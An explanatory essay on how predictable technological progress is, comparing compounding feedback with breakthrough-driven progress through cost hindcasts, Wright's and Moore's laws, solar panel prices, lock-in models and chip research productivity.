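# How Predictable Is Progress That Feeds on Itself, Compared With Progress That Waits for Breakthroughs?

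## Two kinds of progress and what it means to predict them

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict how good, cheap or widespread a technology will be at a later date, or when a particular invention will arrive. Its simplest method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster works out how fast a quantity has changed over past years and extends that trend. This suits something like the cost of a manufactured good, which changes a little every year. It is much less useful for predicting when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture, because there is no obvious quantity to extend before the proof.

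A common explanation is that the predictability of progress depends on what drives it. In some fields, the results of past progress become inputs to further progress, which is called compounding feedback. For example, engineers design new computer chips on machines that run on older ones. Other fields depend on discrete breakthroughs, single discoveries that supply most of an advance and whose dates can't be predicted from earlier progress. Compounding progress seems easier to predict because it looks like a curve that can be extended, while a breakthrough looks like luck. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a well-known version of the compounding argument in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. He argued that evolution, including that of technology, uses the methods of each stage to create the next, so the rate of progress increases exponentially.

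This question now has practical importance in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes signs over the past year that AI systems are speeding up AI research itself. Even if that makes AI a compounding field, it does not necessarily follow that its progress will keep to a curve from which we can predict the dates of future advances.

The intuition is partly right, but it can be very hard to predict the timing of progress that feeds on itself, and easy to predict the timing of progress that involves no feedback.

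### Errors, ranges and what the forecast is about

Predictability depends on how small the errors are in forecasts made in advance, and on whether the forecast ranges contain the outcome as often as stated. The second property is called calibration, and *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes a simple check for it: a 90% range should, over time, cover roughly 90% of outcomes. Because a forecaster can pass this check with ranges so wide that they are almost useless, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) pairs calibration with sharpness, the narrowness of the ranges. Both are needed, since narrow ranges can't be trusted if they are badly calibrated.

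Researchers can measure forecast errors without waiting decades by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available up to some past year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the cost records of 53 technologies. They extrapolated from the previous five yearly changes and compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a permanent random shock. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misestimating the steady yearly change. With m = 5, the typical error ten years out is five times the error one year out. The model fitted the actual errors well once they allowed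 shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated.

Fast progress is not necessarily predictable. In the same records, technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly shocks, and a straight line through the 53 cases accounts for 87% of the variation in shock size. American milk became about 2% cheaper per year, with shocks of around 2%. DNA sequencing became more than 50% cheaper per year, and a typical shock moved the cost off its trend by a factor of about 2.3. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology trade risk against return.

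Smoothness is a separate matter. A trend is smooth if gains arrive in small, regular amounts, and it has a discontinuity if a single jump is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) uses the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making AI that produced poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Each paper improved a little on the one before, so the progress was smooth but also extremely fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

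Progress can have a respectable long-run average and still be very uneven. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied catalogue records of about 1.74 million electronic components and counted an advance as substantial when the leading products improved by more than about 26% between observations. Across the 29 capabilities they examined closely, 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast the advances for a wider set of 204 capabilities, adding data on the range of products and on competition between manufacturers did not help. Extending the average rate might predict the level a decade from now quite well, but give little idea of which year will bring the next jump.

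So it matters a good deal what is being forecast. A level forecast gives the value of some quantity in a given year, and a date forecast gives the year in which the quantity reaches a given value. Forecasting a particular capability also requires knowing which value corresponds to it, and this is often the hard part. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate about how abruptly AI will change the world, illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it climbs from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while the year it climbs from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

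Suppose the forecaster in this example knows the critical score only to within a factor of nine. With the score tripling every year, the date is uncertain by two years. If the score grew by 10% a year, the date would be uncertain by 23 years. Fast growth can therefore make dates easier to forecast, even though it tends to make levels harder to forecast.

### Progress that builds on itself

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3.

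Let A stand for the level of technology already reached and dA/dt for new progress per year. Feedback strength, written E, is the total elasticity of new progress to A, with other inputs fixed. If E is constant, then

dA/dt = g · A^E

Each year's progress equals a constant g, which reflects the staff, money and equipment at work, multiplied by the present level, A, raised to the power E. If E is zero, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g · A^(E−1). If E is below one, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as A rises. If E equals one, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If E is above one, the growth rate rises with A even if nobody adds staff or equipment, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

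A technology can feed back on itself along several routes, so the elasticity has to be a total. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results. As an invented example, suppose better algorithms make further algorithms easier to find with an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose they also raise the capability of AI systems with an elasticity of 0.5, and that capability speeds up the search for algorithms with an elasticity of 0.8. Then E is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7, and growth still slows despite the two feedback loops.

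The table applies the law to a technology that starts at A = 1 with g = 0.1, so initial growth is 10% a year in every case. The last column shows what happens to the lead if a lucky start puts A 10% ahead of schedule.

| Feedback strength E | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A after 19 years | A 10% lead, 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 10% |
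| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 400 | 22% |

The formula gives hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity in year 20 if E is 1.5 and in year 25 if E is 1.4.

Kurzweil infers exponential growth from the existence of feedback without considering the elasticity, on which the conclusion depends. Most technologies arguably have feedback loops, yet Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts the elasticity well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth in such industries requires ever more research effort, so anyone who extends the curve is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the effort will keep growing.

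After five years the three curves in the table lie within 15% of each other, so with noise of the size that Farmer and Lafond found in fast-moving technologies, nobody could tell from the curve alone which regime applied. Errors also matter more when feedback is stronger. An early lead or delay gradually fades if E is below one but grows if E is above one. E can also change over time, since a scarce input such as computing power or skilled labour can weaken a loop that was strong a few years before.

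### Waiting for a single discovery

The standard way to model a breakthrough starts from its hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If this rate is a constant h, the chance that the breakthrough still has not happened after t years is e^(−ht). The average wait and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, are both 1/h.

If a discovery has a constant hazard of one in thirty per year, the mean wait is 30 years. The central 90% range runs from about 1.5 years to about 90, with a 5% chance that the discovery comes sooner and a 5% chance that it comes later. This is the best forecast a perfectly calibrated forecaster can offer, and it requires knowing the hazard exactly, which nobody does in practice. Waiting does not improve the forecast, because after 30 years without the discovery, the expected wait is still another 30 years.

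Breakthroughs in real fields may be even harder to predict than they would be under a constant hazard. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. For each task, Yin and Wang counted how many attempts passed before someone set a new record. If the hazard were constant, the time since the last record would not help predict the time to the next. But in all nine domains, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to go on without one. Very long waits were also far more common than the exponential formula predicts.

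Their explanation is that a success makes a series of easy refinements possible, which come close together and then run out. Ignorance of the hazard would produce a similar pattern, because a long drought is evidence that a problem is harder than people thought. The study counts attempts instead of years, and records of any size instead of famous discoveries, so it is only loosely relevant to when any one breakthrough will happen. But it doesn't support the idea that a long drought makes a breakthrough more likely.

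### A hundred small steps

Suppose the same 30 years consist of 100 steps, one after another, each with its own constant hazard and a mean wait of 0.3 years. When waits are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Each step has a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, so the total variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3 years, compared with 30 for the single discovery. The central 90% range shrinks to roughly 25 to 35 years. For n equal steps, the standard deviation is the mean total wait divided by √n. The range shrinks because short and long waits largely cancel out, even though the individual steps are no easier to predict.

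The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. He points out that when a paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, the results follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. He takes this as a sign that no field depends much more than the others on large advances. Citations are a rough measure, and Hanson acknowledges that they could reflect an advance's rank within its field more than its size, though he considers this unlikely.

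Even when there are many steps, their delays largely cancel out only if the steps are of comparable length and the delays are independent. If one of the hundred steps accounts for half of the expected 30 years, the standard deviation is about 15 years, and the other ninety-nine add very little to it. Independence is also hard to achieve in research. Molecules in a gas move almost independently, which is why the pressure of a gas is predictable although the path of a molecule is not. But research projects share funding, equipment, export rules and fashions, and a recession or a war slows all of them together. If the durations of any two steps have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3 years to 9.9, and at that correlation, dividing the work into smaller steps never brings it below 9.5.

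Yin and Wang's data suggest that this is a serious problem. If records arrived independently, the variance in their number would be no larger than the average number. Yin and Wang found that the variance grew roughly as the square of the average, because "bursts breed bursts and stalls breed stalls". In their model, going from ten thousand attempts to a million reduces the spread relative to the average by less than a fifth. If records were independent and every attempt had the same chance of setting one, the reduction would be nine-tenths. They conclude that progress of this kind is somewhat predictable in the short run but unpredictable in the long run.

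The calculation that cut the standard deviation from 30 years to 3 involved no feedback. The gain came entirely from the number of steps and their independence, though it is intuitive to attribute it to feedback when thinking about compounding curves. Feedback can make the date harder to forecast. If the hundred steps still take 30 years on average, but each takes on average 5% less time than the one before, the early steps take up most of the wait. Luck in those few steps then matters more, and the standard deviation rises from 3 years to 4.8. If each step takes 20% less time than the last, it rises to 10. A forecaster who waits can be more precise, however. In the 20% case, once ten steps are complete, only about three years remain on average, give or take one.

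Counting steps can also mislead, because later steps may be smaller. *Question 5 the timeline hyperparameter*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating when human-level AI will arrive by asking how many breakthroughs are still missing and whether the gaps between them will shrink. One reader replied with an example called "Zeno's breakthrough". Discoveries arrive after gaps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a year, which looks like acceleration, but each adds half as much knowledge as the one before. Knowledge gained per year therefore falls throughout, and the total never exceeds twice the first discovery. Anyone who plots only the dates will miss this slowdown until the discoveries become too small to count as breakthroughs.

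Before trusting a predicted date for a future technology, one has to ask what people are measuring and whether it tracks the thing they care about. One also has to ask what feeds back into further progress and how strongly, how many separate steps remain whose delays would not share a common cause, and how accurate forecasts made in advance have been. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) shows why this last question differs from asking how the technology developed. Steamships cut the time of an Atlantic crossing along what now looks like a straight line, and at that rate they would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. But when aircraft arrived, the steamship trend could just as well have been exponential. A forecaster who extended an exponential at the time would also have been wrong, but by much less than 500 years.

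## Solar panels, where costs are predictable and winners less so

In 1956, enough solar cells to produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the same capacity cost 82 cents, making it more than 2,000 times cheaper after inflation. Farmer and Lafond, who give these prices, point out that coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and that nuclear electricity has become more expensive since the first commercial plant opened, also in 1956.

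The usual explanation for the fall in solar costs is a feedback loop. As manufacturers gain experience making panels, they waste less material, run their factories faster and build bigger ones, so each panel costs less. Lower prices bring in buyers who could not justify the expense before, and their orders raise production, which adds more experience. The early customers were satellite builders, and homeowners and power companies came much later.

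The engineer Theodore Wright described the link between experience and cost in 1936, using the cost of airplanes. Wright's law, also called the learning curve, is

c = B · x^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, x is the total number of units ever produced, B is a constant and w is the percentage by which cost falls when x rises by 1%. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar costs fell by about 10% a year over the long run and that solar energy production grew by 44% a year over three decades. Those two rates imply a w of about 0.29, so each doubling of total production made solar about 18% cheaper.

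Wright's law covers only part of the loop, and the rest depends on how buyers respond to price. If a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by ε%, then a 1% increase in experience raises yearly production by w × ε percent, and this product is the feedback strength E. With w at 0.29, the loop alone produces exponential growth in experience only if ε is about 3.5, which is a very strong response. Subsidies and climate policy also raised demand for panels over those decades, so the loop was probably weaker than the exponential growth suggests.

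### Experience or the calendar

The simplest alternative to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, the rule about computer chips. Under it, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced.

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. If experience grows exponentially at a rate s, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially at the rate w × s, which is the pattern Moore's law describes. Sahal noticed this in 1979, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested it on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When they calculated w from the rates at which cost fell and production grew, it closely matched the w they got by fitting Wright's law directly.

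They also compared six formulas by hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

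A forecaster who knows about the feedback loop, and even knows how many panels factories will produce, predicts solar costs hardly better than one who simply extends the past cost trend. This counts against the idea that feedback makes solar costs predictable. The loop may well cause the progress, but the forecaster relies on the fact that production and cost have both changed at steady rates, and a technology could have steady rates for other reasons.

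The distinction matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise panels, because under Wright's law buying more of them makes later ones cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law it makes no difference. The best way to tell the two laws apart is to find cases where production changed suddenly, such as in wartime, but Nagy and colleagues had too few. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of American production in the Second World War which indicates that extra demand did bring costs down. But even there, Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predicted about equally well, and Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the best method an open question.

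Solar power will eventually help settle whether costs fall with time or with experience, because its growth has to slow. At current growth rates, the researchers calculate, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast a median solar cost in 2050 of $8 per megawatt-hour if the yearly trend continues, or $12 to $15 if cost follows experience and deployment slows.

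### The size of the errors

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show how far such forecasts tend to miss. With y for the logarithm of cost, their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the yearly volatility. If a shortage of materials raises the price of panels by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price and applies the usual percentage fall from there. The older approach fits a straight line through the whole record, which in effect assumes that the price will soon return to the line. Nagy and colleagues did this just after panel prices had risen, so their solar forecast begins with a sharp one-year drop. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for the next few years.

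For a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the standard deviation of the error in log cost is about

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

For a technology with K = 0.15 and 20 years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20), or about 0.58 in log cost. That is a factor of about 1.8 either way. If the central forecast is $1, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the cost will lie between 56 cents and $1.80. If the technology's log cost falls by 0.10 a year, an error of one standard deviation equals about six years of progress.

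Farmer and Lafond also used the formula to test the method on many short records at once. They divided each forecast error by the technology's recent volatility and by the square root in the formula. If all the technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should form a single bell-shaped distribution, whether they come from a one-year forecast for beer or a fifteen-year forecast for transistors. A forecaster can then use forecast errors for chemicals and televisions to judge how wide the range for solar panels should be.

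The plain model failed this test, with squared errors about twice as large as predicted. The predictions matched the errors well at horizons up to 20 years once Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock carry over into the next at a rate of 0.63. With that correction, the factor of 1.8 in the example becomes about 2.2, and six years become nearly eight. They chose 0.63 to fit these same errors, which is a weakness, though it is only one number fitted to thousands of forecasts. Beyond 11 years, progress also seemed slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to be sure.

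The table applies the formula to both level and date forecasts. It uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility for four technologies and, for comparison, assumes 20 years of data for each. The last column divides the error by the yearly drift to give a rough error in the date at which the technology reaches a given cost.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility K | Typical error in cost after 10 years | Same error in years of progress |
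|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | factor of 1.1 | 4 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 1.8 | 6 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.5 | 2 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 25 | 4 |

A forecaster would predict the cost of DNA sequencing much less accurately than the cost of milk, but would predict when each will reach a given cost about equally well. Solar panels have the largest date error of the four. They are a famous success for trend extrapolation, but their cost was quite volatile relative to how fast it fell.

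### Solar forecasts against actual prices

Much of the official thinking about future energy costs comes from integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy and climate that inform the UN's climate panel. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total fall of 23% and the most optimistic implied less than 46%, while the cost actually fell by about 80%.

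The modellers call these figures projections rather than forecasts, which only partly excuses the errors, because most of the figures were too high. Projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, were also too high, even in its scenarios with the most aggressive climate policy. Way and colleagues think excessive caution built into the models is an important reason. Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers added floors below which costs could not fall and limits on how quickly anyone could build. Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below those floors.

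Simple extrapolation did much better, but it was still too pessimistic. Ten years at the long-run rate of 10% would have made solar about 65% cheaper, but that cost is still nearly 1.8 times the actual one. The error is, by coincidence, almost the same as the typical error in the worked example. A forecast with a realistic range would have allowed for it, but anyone who treated the trend line as exact would have expected solar to reach its actual cost about six years later than it did.

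Farmer and Lafond published a solar forecast in 2015, starting from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt. They fitted 33 years of data, with μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. Their formula gives a median of about 30 cents for 2023, with a two-in-three range from roughly 15 to 62 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer give the 2023 price as 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The price was two or three years ahead of the median and well inside the range. The forecast succeeded, but one result can't show that the range was the right width, because a range half as wide would also have contained it.

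Individual experts have a mixed record. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, so experts can be too optimistic about new technology as well as too pessimistic. When they compared their own solar forecast with the ranges individual experts gave for the cost of solar electricity, the experts' ranges looked narrow. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forecasts covered different costs.

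Way and colleagues tested the Wright's law version of the method more broadly, on past data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen). For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, as expected from a short and volatile record. But these hindcasts had a large advantage because they used the actual later production figures, which nobody would have had at the time. They test whether a forecaster can predict cost given production, which is easier than predicting cost in a given year.

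Predicting production is harder than predicting cost. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough illustration without error estimates, and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. With a year to go, solar is still far below that share. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of work on these cost models. The same group has since turned to how predictably new technologies spread, the subject of an August 2026 paper listed by INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work.

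Even the better-tested cost forecasts are very uncertain over long periods. Assuming a fast move away from fossil fuels, Way and colleagues give a 95% range of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050. An investor would probably want a narrower range. But even $40 is well below the roughly $100 that many energy sources cost when the paper was written, and that may be all a government choosing between technologies needs to know.

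Solar costs in climate models are now much closer to Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecasts. They compared their forecasts with about 570 more recent scenarios from 13 models, and 85% of the scenarios' solar costs were still above the forecast median. They attribute most of the gap to out-of-date starting prices, and correcting those prices largely closes it. The models' range of outcomes is still too narrow, since none of them has solar costs in the lowest 15% of the forecast distribution.

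### Technologies that never get a curve

All of this evidence comes from technologies that people made and sold for long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which excluded products that failed sooner and promising designs that nobody manufactured. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn.

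That second filter relies on hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond judged significance on each full record, including the years that their hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known whether the technology would still count as improving at the end. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they discarded half the technologies at random, but this check cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole collection.

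There are many omitted cases. Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies have roughly constant costs after inflation. Companies have captured carbon dioxide for use in oil fields for 50 years, but despite that effort and experience, costs have not fallen. Better extraction methods for coal and oil have roughly offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. In such cases w is close to zero, so the loop never starts, however much people produce.

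The hindcasts support predictions only for technologies that have sold for a decade or more and whose costs have been falling steadily. Those costs will probably keep falling at a similar rate, and the size of the forecast errors is known. This would not have helped anyone choose between solar cells and nuclear plants in 1958, when both were new.

Some parts of a technology can also improve while others do not. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation, wiring and permits. For solar, both costs have fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. Turbines became cheaper per unit of power largely by growing, which made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size.

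A component whose cost isn't falling can go unnoticed while it is a small share of the total. Suppose half of a product's cost falls by 12% a year and the other half is fixed. The total falls by an average of 4.4% a year over the first decade but only 1.7% over the second, although the improving part is still falling by 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour for this reason, whereas four years earlier Farmer and his co-authors on the Way study knew of no empirical evidence for cost floors of any kind. The modellers who assumed floors for solar were wrong, but it is reasonable to forecast one when a measured component has stopped improving.

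### Chance and the choice of a winner

Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the price of a solar panel fell about a thousandfold between 1957 and 2005, and about tenfold after that. Chinese panels entered the world market in 2007, and China now makes most of the world's supply. Someone who extended the cost curve in 2005 could have forecast today's prices fairly well without knowing who would sell the panels.

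The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the classic account of why winners can be hard to predict in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because it gets cheaper, more reliable or easier to find parts for. A customer who prefers A will still choose B if B's lead in adopters is large enough to outweigh that preference.

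Without that benefit from earlier adopters, the result is easy to forecast. Each customer chooses the technology they prefer, which is equally likely to be A or its rival, and after 10,000 customers A's share will almost certainly be between 49% and 51%. Now suppose a lead of ten adopters is enough to outweigh anyone's preference. The lead drifts up and down at random until one technology gets ten ahead, which takes 100 customers on average. From then on everyone chooses the leader, and its share climbs towards 100%. Customers' tastes are the same in both cases, but with feedback A is equally likely to end up with almost all of the market or almost none of it.

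In Arthur's model, the outcome is uncertain only at the beginning. When A is two adopters ahead, it has a 60% chance of winning. At five ahead the chance is 75%, and at ten A is certain to win. The better technology may still lose. If B starts out worse but would improve faster with use, customers who consider only what is available today may never use it enough for it to improve.

Wright's law produces the same effect if rival designs learn separately. A small difference in price will often make buyers switch between similar panels, but it will barely change how many panels the world buys. Feedback can therefore be strong between competitors even when it is weak for the industry as a whole. Suppose design A has 55% of all past production and design B has 45%, with w at 0.3 for both. If a 1% price advantage raises A's sales relative to B's by 10%, A will take about 65% of new sales and pull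 further ahead. If the same advantage raises them by only 2%, A will take about 53% and its lead will shrink. When both designs learn at the same rate, the future price of panels is much the same whichever design wins, so it can be predicted even when the winner can't.

In Arthur's model, experience with one design improves only that design. In practice, engineers change jobs, suppliers sell the same machines to everyone and firms copy one another. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that when a country's solar installation costs are above or below the world average, the gap shrinks with a time constant of about six and a half years. They suggest that countries learn from one another. Where experience spreads, an early lead is worth less and fades sooner, so lock-in is less likely than in the model.

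History normally runs once, so nobody can check how often a different winner would have emerged. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times in parallel. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned some participants to an independent group that couldn't see other people's choices. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads.

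They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If quality alone decided success, every world would produce nearly the same chart and the average difference would be close to zero. They measured quality by the songs' popularity in the independent group. In a second version of the experiment, the website also ranked the songs by downloads, which strengthened the influence of earlier participants.

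Salganik and colleagues found that a song's success was less predictable when people could see what others had chosen, and even less predictable when that influence was stronger. Success was also more unequal, with popular songs taking a larger share. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

It is unclear how far this carries over to technology. A power company buying panels compares prices and test results, and has far more reason to choose well than a teenager picking a free song, so quality should count for more. But a panel design gets cheaper as factories make more of it, so an early lead can create a real advantage, whereas downloads could only make a song seem better. The experiment is good evidence that feedback between choices can make winners unpredictable, even when the options are fixed and the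 crowd is large. It doesn't measure how much luck was involved in solar power, where there is only one history to observe.

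## Computer chips and a list of forecasts from 1967

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based the most famous trend extrapolation in technology on five data points for the number of components (mostly transistors) on the most economical chips between 1959 and 1964. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through the points, which implied a doubling every 12 months, and extended it ten years. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted 65,000 components on a single chip by 1975.

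According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the number doubled nine times in those ten years instead of ten, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two, or about a year early. That is a small error for a forecast based on five data points. If component counts were as volatile as transistor prices, a ten-year forecast from so few points would typically miss by a factor of about four.

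In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast. He had separated the past gains by cause, and he thought one cause, layouts that wasted less of the chip's surface, could contribute little more. He therefore expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by about 1980. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes growth at that rate as remarkably steady for nearly half a century from 1971.

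If Moore had kept to yearly doubling in 1975, his forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 740,000 by 2014. The forecast that made trend extrapolation famous succeeded because Moore stopped extrapolating the old trend, for engineering reasons that nobody could have inferred from a chart of component counts.

### A forecast that became a target

Better chips help produce the next chips in two main ways. Engineers use computers to design and test new circuits, and no team could lay out billions of transistors by hand, as engineers once did with a few thousand. Better chips also attract more customers, whose money pays for research and the next factory.

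Moore's forecast added another loop. Each new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software, which different companies spend years developing. A supplier has no buyers if it is ready two years early and loses the business if it is two years late, so all the suppliers benefit from a shared date. From the early 1990s the industry published a roadmap of what each generation would require and when. The Next Wave (2011), a US government technology journal, describes how an observation about computing power came to set benchmarks. The IEEE, an engineers' society that reprinted Moore's article in 2006, called Moore's law a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

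The roadmap worked more like a thermostat than like compounding feedback, because a company that fell behind schedule had a reason to hire more engineers, while one that got ahead had little reason to hurry. People with a target try to catch up after a bad year, whereas in the random-walk model of solar costs, a bad year shifts the path permanently. The roadmap probably made the dates of new chip generations easier to predict than they would have been without it.

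Moore's forecast can't have created the trend, however. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, credits the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart with noticing in 1960 that circuits were shrinking, five years before Moore's article. Yearly doubling was also a well-known published forecast, but publishing it did not make it come true after 1975. A target can steady a rate of progress only if engineers can achieve that rate and someone will pay for it.

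### The rising price of each doubling

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Depending on which spending they counted, the increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

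Their model makes it possible to calculate the feedback strength, E. With A for chip density and S for research effort,

dA/dt = α · S · A^(1−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further growth gets harder as density rises. For a fixed S, E is 1 − β. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher, fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, so E is 0.8.

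An E of 0.8 is strong feedback, but still below one. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the formula implies that density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%.

Some readers think the rise in research effort needs no explanation. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become tens of millions of times denser, and asks why anyone would expect the next doubling to take no more researchers than the first. The blog Slate Star Codex argues that we should expect constant growth from exponentially rising inputs by default. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, the American economy would now be growing by about 50% a year. Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a typical discovery shrinks transistors by some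 percentage, so it should raise density by the same percentage whether a chip has a hundred transistors or a million. The two sides disagree about which result should be surprising, but either way, keeping density growing at the same rate requires research effort to double about every ten years.

The extra money may itself have been a product of feedback, since better chips brought in the sales that paid for it. Effort rose by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in density. If better chips caused all of that increase, the sales loop would add 0.2 to E and bring the total to one, the value that exponential growth requires. But the same calculation gives one for any industry with steady growth, so it isn't evidence that the loop was that strong. Bloom and colleagues do think fast-growing demand for chips is a plausible explanation for the spending. They also note that the doubling was often a goal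 of research programmes. Companies may have kept the curve steady partly by spending whatever it took to stay on schedule.

Progress can be steady without strong feedback. Bloom and colleagues estimate β for soybean yields at between 3.8 and 6.3, depending on which research they count. That puts E far below zero, so each improvement made the next one much harder. Yet yields rose at a fairly constant rate of about 1% a year for decades, because research effort grew many times over. On a chart, soybean yields look as regular as chips, although the feedback in the two fields is very different.

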